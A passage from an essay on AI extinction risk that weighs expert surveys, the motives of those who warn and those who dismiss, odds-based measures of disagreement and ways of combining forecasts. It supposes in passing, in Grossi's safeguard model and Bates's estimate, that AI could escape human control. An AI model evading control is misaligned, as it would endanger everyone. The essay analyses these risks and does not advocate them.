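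He may also overstate how much the warnings help. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies the claim that such warnings increase hype and investment as one step in the argument that they distract from present harms. For that claim to be true, investors would have to put in more money because of the warnings, not just at the same time. Meta, by comparison, was one of the largest investors in AI while LeCun, its best-known scientist, was dismissing fears of extinction.

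### Whether the warnings protect the leading companies

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 AI industry employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI work. Asking for limits on their own industry seems to go against their interests. But on Andreessen's account, the leaders of an industry may welcome rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and the signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

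Limits on AI could protect the leading companies or hold them back, depending on the rules. Requiring every developer to have an expensive license would hurt start-ups most, while capping the power of the most advanced systems would make the leaders wait as others caught up. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools and doesn't settle which rules should follow, so people could support it whether or not they wanted to protect the leaders. One of its best-known signers, John Schulman, is the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much smaller company that a license system might hurt.

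*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy mostly because they already have power and money, and that companies in every industry prefer to regulate themselves. Fear of extinction gives governments another reason not to allow this. The suspicion is therefore a good reason to examine any proposed rule and ask who gains from it, but not much of a reason to think the danger is unreal, because a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

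### Whether ideology, salaries or pride do better

Worry about extinction is also found outside the subculture it is said to come from. The median estimate among AI researchers in general was 5%, and researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same figure. The median among AI safety leaders was 25%, and self-selection could account for much of that gap, but it can't account for the 5%. Whittaker and Zuboff's complaint about distraction doesn't show that the worry is mistaken either, since a true warning can also distract people from other problems.

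Salaries don't explain skepticism any better. If skepticism came from salaries, people in industry would be less worried than academics, and employees wouldn't ask for limits. But industry researchers were slightly less confident than academics on Field's off-switch statement, and among 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, those at the leading companies also took an intelligence explosion more seriously. Salaries also can't explain the skepticism of Marcus or Emily Bender, who made their careers as critics of the technology. They could explain some reassuring statements by executives, who have the most to lose from regulation and whose words can move a share price.

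Yampolskiy's supporters would have to fall back on pride to explain critics like these. Pride should be strongest where machines threaten people's own skills, and mathematics is now the clearest case. Yet Daniel Litt, who used to post AI's mathematical mistakes, now openly credits it with major results. He is only one person, and accepting that machines are capable isn't the same as accepting that they are dangerous. But nobody has shown that pride keeps skeptics skeptical, and most of them have given arguments that others can respond to.

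### How much weight is left

A shared motive makes a large group count for much less than its numbers suggest. Suppose that n people each give an estimate and that their errors have a correlation of r with one another, because they share an employer, friends or money at stake. Their average is then about as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. If r is 0.2, a hundred people are worth about 4.8 independent ones and 1,171 are worth about 5. The last thousand signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* would add almost nothing to the first hundred as evidence about AI, though they would still be evidence of what employees think. The same applies to any group of skeptics who share an employer or a profession.

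Discounting an opinion isn't evidence for the opposite opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who ignored the experts would see a 1% chance that the danger of catastrophe is real. Insiders have a 50% chance of sounding the alarm if it is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Warnings are then five times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing them raises the probability to 4.8%. If insiders also have a motive to exaggerate, the two chances might become 55% and 30%, and their warnings would raise the probability only to 1.8%. If they were equally likely to give warnings whether or not the danger was real, the probability would stay at 1%. It would fall below 1% only if they were less likely to give warnings when the danger was real.

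Given the evidence about motives, executives' public statements deserve the largest discount, whether they are frightening or soothing. Employees and former employees deserve a smaller one, since they give something up by resigning, but the opinions of many of them should count as those of only a few. AI safety leaders' estimates are informative about the arguments, but their 25% figure is a poor guide to how the arguments strike people who hadn't already accepted them. Marketing and salaries give little reason to discount academic researchers' anonymous answers, though their estimates have other weaknesses.

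The same standard applies to skeptics. If a researcher dismisses the danger without having read the case for it, their opinion on that question should count for less, however good their neural networks are. Narayanan and Kapoor have read the case and published a long reply, and they work at a university, so neither unfamiliarity nor a technology company's salary is a reason to discount their view.

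## Whether deference to experts counts equally against both sides

Even after the discounts for money and self-selection, what AI researchers think about extinction carries some weight. People tend to use it against one side only, telling either the person who is sure of doom or the person who finds the idea ridiculous to listen to the experts. The argument that the advice applies to both has four steps:

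1. People with no special claim to better judgment should move their credence toward that of the expert class.
2. The rule is the same whether they started above the experts or below them.
3. On extinction, a credence near zero departs from the experts' credence, and so does a credence near one.
4. So a person near zero should move up for the same reason that a person near one should move down, and people who start equally far away should move equally far.

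Lewis's oak tree example shows why the direction of disagreement doesn't matter. Adam has to lower his confidence that the tree is an oak and Beatrice has to raise hers, and it makes no difference to Oliver which of them doubts it.

Lewis also thinks a modest person can sometimes give a claim a probability close to zero. He put the chance that anyone has ever achieved cold fusion (nuclear fusion at room temperature) at about 1 in 100,000, and the chance that extrasensory perception exists at about 1 in a million, because scientists reject both almost unanimously. But he gave about 10% each to the existence of God and to a kind of free will that earlier causes don't determine, because a respectable minority of well-informed people believe in each. A larger minority takes extinction from AI seriously: more than a third of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an outcome that bad at least a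 10% chance. Someone who follows Lewis therefore can't dismiss it like cold fusion, but the median answer was 5%, so they can't treat it as nearly certain either.

### Measuring the distance

Odds are a natural way to measure whether two people are equally far from the experts. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, you multiply the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio between two people's odds is therefore the strength of the evidence that would take a reasonable person from one view to the other.

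The experts' 5% chance of extinction is odds of 1 to 19. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, or 1 to 999, needs evidence that lowers those odds by a factor of about 53, and someone at 90%, or 9 to 1, needs evidence that raises them by a factor of 171. If you toss a coin to test whether it has heads on both sides, each toss that lands heads doubles the odds that it does, so a factor of 53 is equivalent to slightly less than six heads in a row, and 171 to between seven and eight. The evidence has to be something the experts lack or have misjudged, because the 5% already reflects what they know.

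| Credence in extinction | Odds | Factor separating it from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 to 999,999 | 53,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 526 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 53 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 1 to 262 | 14 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 5.2 |
| 5% (AI researchers' median) | 1 to 19 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2.1 |
| 25% (AI safety leaders' median) | 1 to 3 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 |
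| 90% | 9 to 1 | 171 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1,881 |

The superforecasters differ more from the researchers than the AI safety leaders do. Some of that gap may not be disagreement, because the superforecasters estimated the risk up to 2100, while most of the researchers estimated it with no end date.

On these figures, the pessimist at 90% needs about three times as much evidence as the skeptic at 0.1%. But the order depends on which survey answer we use. Researchers who read a question about losing control of AI gave a median of 10%. Starting from that median, the skeptic needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 111, and the pessimist needs a factor of only 81. Starting from the mean of 16.2%, they need factors of 193 and 47. Both need the same factor if the experts' figure is about 8.7%. The survey therefore doesn't settle which of them disagrees more with AI researchers.

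A skeptic could object that odds exaggerate small differences. In percentage points, 0.1% is only 4.9 away from 5%, while 90% is 85 away, and a forecast below 5% can't miss it by more than 5 points. Many forecasting contests score people by squared error. If the true chance is 5%, the average penalty for a forecast of 90% is about 15 times the penalty for 0.1%. That is a fair reason to think the pessimist's error would be larger. But squared error doesn't measure how much evidence either of them needs, and a 5% risk implies 50 times as many expected deaths as a 0.1% risk.

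The skeptic looks more extreme on another test, which is how much chance each person can give to their opponents being right. Suppose some experts put the risk at 20%. A person whose overall credence is 0.1% can give those experts at most a 0.5% chance of being right, because 0.5% of 20% is already 0.1%. A person at 90% can give a 10% chance to experts who put the risk at 1%.

Odds seem the best of these measures here, because the question is how good a reason someone needs to disagree. They are least reliable for very low probabilities, where people's answers depend heavily on whether they give a percentage or "1 in X". So someone who says 1 in a million may not be a hundred times as far from the experts as someone who says 1 in 10,000.

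### Combining experts who disagree

So far the calculation has treated the experts as if they had a single opinion, but they disagree enormously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five equally good experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

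(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042

This is a probability of about 4.0%. None of the three results is near zero or one, but one more expert can shift some of them much more easily than others.

| Method | The five experts | With a sixth at 1 in a million | With a sixth at 999,999 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 3% | 12.5% |
| Mean | 15.2% | 12.7% | 29.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 0.7% | 42% |

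*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum essay, objects to the geometric mean partly for this reason. One unreliable source can have an unlimited effect on it, but can't move the mean of a large group very much. The essay also holds that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing under your car and another gives it one in a billion. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 95,000, and most drivers would accept that risk. The mean probability is 5%, and a sensible driver would turn around, because the first engineer may have seen a crack. If you knew that the second engineer had just spent a week inspecting the bridge, you would want a method that gave the lower estimate more influence.

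The choice of averaging method can change the headline figure. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from AGI that escapes control at about 1.6%, and argued that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. One commenter on the essay thought the geometric mean of odds was a good default for combining the estimates of equally good forecasters, with a number of exceptions, and mentioned that the philosopher Toby Ord had objected to it. People have a motive to prefer the geometric mean if they want a low figure and the ordinary mean if they want a high one. For our five experts, though, switching methods only moves the combined estimate between 4% and 15%.

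A combined estimate can also lie outside the experts' range, as with Hal Finney's two coins. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who has seen one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If two experts both saw that toss, their joint estimate should stay at 2/3, but if they saw two different tosses that each landed heads, it should be 3/4. This is why forecasters often average a group's estimates and then move the average closer to 0 or 1, which they call extremizing.

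*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes this as pushing the average away from the prior, the probability one would have given before seeing any evidence. The direction of the push therefore depends on the prior. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts with separate evidence both end up at 25%. If they started at 50%, each has found evidence against the claim, and their combined estimate should be 10%. If they started at 10%, each has found evidence for it, and their combined estimate should be 50%.

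This matters for AI because extremizing is the one respectable way to turn our five experts' answers into a figure near zero. If their evidence differs enough to justify squaring the factor by which they moved the odds away from the prior, their 4.0% becomes 0.18% with a prior of 50%, but 15% with a prior of 1%. Most skeptics start from a very low prior for extinction, so for them extremizing raises the estimate. In practice, it probably shouldn't change the estimate much in either direction, because AI researchers mostly know the same results.

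### Reasons for treating the two sides differently

People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and skeptics often cite this as a reason to discount the latest prediction. It is a strong reason to doubt an estimate of 90%. A failed prophecy is 9.5 times as likely if the true chance is 5% as it is if the true chance is 90% (0.95/0.10). Three failures of comparable predictions would give a factor of 857, far more than the factor of 171 the pessimist already needed to move from 5% to 90%.

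The same record gives much less support to a skeptic who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%. Survival is 99.9% likely on the skeptic's figure and 95% likely on the researchers', so each survival favors the skeptic by a factor of only 1.05. Moving from 5% to 0.1% requires a factor of 53, which would take about 79 earlier cases in which the people who built a technology gave extinction a median probability of 5% and humanity survived. Hardly any such cases exist. Most people who wrongly predicted the end of the world were preachers, and surveyed specialists rarely shared their views.

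*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues from base rates, meaning how often something has happened before. Human extinction has never happened, so on this view any estimate should start from zero. But no evidence could raise an estimate that literally started from zero, because zero times any number is zero. A milder version would start from our species having lasted some 300,000 years, which suggests a risk of about 1 in 3,000 per century from dangers that were there all along. That is weak evidence about machines that didn't exist until now. We would also have no record of human extinction however large the risk had been, because nobody would be left to record it. People who fear AI can cite a base rate too, since humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct.

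Claims that a technology is impossible also have a poor record. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the first reactor ran nine years later. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives examples of people failing to foresee how an invention would be used. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of flooded mines, and Bell Laboratories at first turned down a patent application for the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. Each side can therefore compare its opponents to people who turned out to be wrong, but must then show that the comparison fits.

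#### The burden of proof

In January 2026 the philosopher Richard Chappell argued in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* that a technology humanity might not survive calls for precautions even if the chance of developing it within a decade is only 1%. A commenter replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the burden of proof is on the person making the claim.

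In a debate or a courtroom, the burden of proof determines who loses if neither side proves its case. A jury can acquit for lack of proof without thinking the defendant is 99.9% likely to be innocent. But a person who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% is 99.9% confident that people will avoid it, and that confidence needs reasons too. Another commenter doubted that the claim was extraordinary, because AGI, unlike telepathy, would break no law of nature, and companies are spending enormous sums on it.

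In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a way to separate the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it. P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Lohn imagines that you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence for a star on one of the six faces, but up to four could have one, because the three hidden faces could all have stars. If you had to name a probability, you might say one in three, based on the faces you have seen. The three answers differ because you haven't seen half the die.

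Lohn wants experts to divide 100% among their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N) and their ignorance. The probability is then C/(C + N). In one study, skeptics had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and worried experts at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same evidence for catastrophe:

| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
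|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried experts | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These figures are Lohn's illustration, and nobody in the study gave them. They show why a lack of evidence for catastrophe isn't enough to bring the probability close to zero, and why a skeptic also needs a good deal of evidence against it. The skeptics in the study offered some, mainly that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly.

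They also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, which is a reason for uncertainty in both directions. Skeptics sometimes tell people who fear AI to widen their error bars. A commenter on *AI Doom and David Hume*, an essay defending reliance on observation, pointed out that the same advice applies to anyone whose estimate is below 0.5%. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student who tried to follow the experts estimated the chance of a permanent catastrophe if AI matches people at tasks such as planning and scientific research. The estimate ranged from 0.1% to 95%. The upper end was so high partly because many skeptics, when read closely, conceded much of what the other side claimed.

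Starting from pure ignorance doesn't help either side. Grossi discusses a model with four safeguards: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the machines have harmless goals, or people manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones fail, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But the safeguards overlap, since people will probably need well-behaved AI to supervise other AI, and that method fails if the machines turn out badly. Grossi's corrections for such overlaps raise the figure to about 10%. Adding one unknown safeguard with a 50% chance of working halves the 6.25%, and adding four cuts it to 0.39%. Since nobody knows how many unknown safeguards there are, Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible basis for any number. One could as easily add unknown dangers, which would raise the figure.

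#### Insiders, majorities and stakes

Many skeptics are insiders such as LeCun, whose views are part of the expert opinion that others defer to. Hinton's views are part of it too, and he has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote to accompany their book. In odds, that is at least 19 times the median. LeCun has given no comparable number, but if his "zero concerns" means anything under about 0.3%, he is about as far from the median as someone at 50%. An outsider who quotes only LeCun then has the same problem as one who quotes only Hinton.

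Most of the AAAI members polled agreed with the skeptics on whether scaling would lead to AGI. Deference therefore required the optimists to move toward the skeptics' view, as one would expect of a rule that applies equally to both sides. Deference also commits people to answers they may not like. Someone who cites AI researchers against scaling has accepted them as the experts, and needs a reason to ignore their median estimate of extinction risk. One possible reason is that the researchers know neural networks better than they know governments. Someone who cites the extinction survey but ignores the poll on scaling can't give that reason, because scaling is the subject the researchers know best. They would have to argue that the results of 2026 have made the poll out of date.

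The worried side also claims an asymmetry, arguing that we should lean toward alarm because missing a real extinction risk is so much worse than raising a false alarm. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell argues that society should invest something in reducing global catastrophes unless it can rule them out with extreme confidence, suggesting a threshold of perhaps one in a million. The researchers' median is 53,000 times higher than that, so very few people can claim good evidence for an estimate below the threshold.

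His argument is about how to act on a credence, though, and gives no reason to raise one. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can support safety research without raising that estimate, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Someone at 5% can oppose a particular law because it would cost too much or do no good. The commenter who raised the burden of proof also thought that plenty of people already worked on AI risk, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Those are objections to spending money, and they would apply even if the risk were 20%. It is equally mistaken to report a higher number because the stakes are high or a lower one for fear of the laws it might justify.

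### Setting the experts aside

Some people reject the argument's first step and hold that nobody should defer to AI researchers about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this on their web page, where they advise readers to compare the two sides' arguments and to treat any explanation of why experts disagree as an afterthought.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard expert disagreement as the sign of an immature technical field, one at the stage of alchemy. Practically all the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they say, would have agreed that a nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, but the three Turing Award winners for deep learning are split two to one over superintelligence. In most fields such immaturity would be reassuring. Physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb, because building one requires detailed understanding.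 AI companies can train ever more capable networks without that understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists growing larger and larger explosives while still arguing about how the explosives work.

The comparison to alchemy is a good answer to people who find the experts' disagreement comforting, but it is less convincing as an account of the state of the field. Experts in mature sciences also disagree when they have to predict what people will do. Climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but economists who accept this still differ widely over how much the warming will cost. Part of the dispute about extinction also depends on predicting people, because it depends on how quickly governments and companies would react. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the field is as ignorant as alchemy, although practitioners' inability to tell what a network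 can do from its weights is some independent evidence that it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the disagreement doesn't establish their thesis. If the field is immature, its 5% estimate deserves less trust, but so does anyone's confident prediction about the same machines. They reply that ignorance makes some outcomes more likely than others. People who don't understand rockets will nearly always fail to reach the Moon, because almost every way of building a rocket would miss it. If almost every way of giving a superintelligence goals is similarly unsafe, ignorance makes disaster the more likely outcome. But a skeptic will deny the comparison and say that engineers can test and correct AI systems as they go. The dispute is then about how hard the engineering problem is, not about the experts.

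Anyone who rejects deference to experts has to stop using it to support their own side too. A skeptic who says that AI researchers can't predict the future can no longer quote LeCun to show that the danger is science fiction, and a pessimist who calls the field alchemy can no longer count the signatures of hundreds of its researchers as support. Permission to override experts is also easy to abuse. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky imagined careless readers asking what physicists would really know about the Higgs boson.

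Rejecting deference to experts doesn't justify returning to the confidence people had before they heard the experts. A skeptic who judges the arguments directly still has to say which step in the argument for AI risk fails and how confident they are that it fails, while a pessimist has to defend every step.

### Arguing one view and betting on another

If everyone deferred, nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. Lewis admits that his rule would be parasitic if we all followed it and stopped thinking for ourselves, because new evidence comes from people who build and test their own models. As with Adam and Beatrice, he recommends keeping two credences, one for arguing and one for acting.

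The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, reached the same conclusion by thinking about finance. In his 2016 Econlib post *You can't have it both ways*, he points out that the stock market is hard to beat only because many investors try to beat it, and that those investors should still advise their mothers to buy index funds. Sumner sees himself as a "worker ant" who pushes economics toward the truth by arguing for his own theory of monetary policy. But he holds that if he became dictator, he should adopt the policy most economists favor, since an outsider would have no objective reason to prefer his view to that of his rival Paul Krugman. He writes that the consensus "is not always correct, but it's the optimal forecast".

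Dissent can be valuable even when nearly every dissenter is wrong. If a hundred researchers each pursue a different unpopular idea, and each idea independently has a 3% chance of being right, then each researcher should bet against their own idea at anything near even odds. But the chance that at least one idea is right is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Neural networks were once an unpopular idea like these. Lewis thinks the best contrarians resemble venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance but still lose most of their bets.

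A reader of Sumner's post pressed him on whether he would overrule the whole committee that sets American interest rates if he had the power, and it was about to repeat the mistakes of 2008 with most economists' support. Sumner said he would let the committee have its way. If he heard that some unidentified economics blogger was about to get that power, he would think it a bad idea, and learning that he was the blogger shouldn't change his mind. The same test applies to the head of an AI company who is privately sure that there is no danger, and to an activist who is sure that only drastic measures can prevent doom. Either might ask whether they would want an unknown person with equally strong convictions to act alone on them.

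Another reader objected that if Sumner would act on the consensus, then the consensus is what he believes, and his own theory is just an inclination he has overruled. That may be right, but it doesn't change the advice. Nintil's *Scott Sumner's amusing philosophy* argues that you ought to believe what seems true to you unless you have reason to think it false, so the fact that a view is yours is a reason to hold it. But learning that most informed people disagree is a reason to think it false. The principle would also justify everyone equally in keeping their view, including people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 99%.

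Sumner trusts markets more than polls of experts, but betting on extinction is harder than betting on interest rates because nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity will die out. He remarked that a 1% chance of a disaster such as nuclear war would hardly show in stock prices, though it would still be a big concern. Anyone who wants the consensus on extinction therefore has to rely on surveys, which come out slowly, and the figures everyone quotes are from 2023. Lewis concedes that people who defer to experts learn late, because they wait for the experts to change their minds. He thinks waiting does more good than harm, since waves of mistaken enthusiasm are more common than revolutions that these people would miss. Someone who expects the next survey to come out higher or lower can already adjust for that, but needs a better reason than their own opinion about AI.

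A skeptic could follow this advice by publishing the strongest case against AI risk, giving 0.1% as the figure it supports, while voting or investing as if the risk were 3%. A pessimist could likewise publish a case for 90% and act on a lower figure. Readers would then learn what each of them had noticed, and both would still take into account what the rest of the field had noticed when they acted.

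Someone who ignores the experts and puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% could still turn out to be closer to the truth than the researchers. A skeptic's overconfidence also doesn't support the pessimists' view. A skeptic who accepts the whole argument for deference and adopts the researchers' median of 5% will still think survival is nineteen times as likely as extinction.
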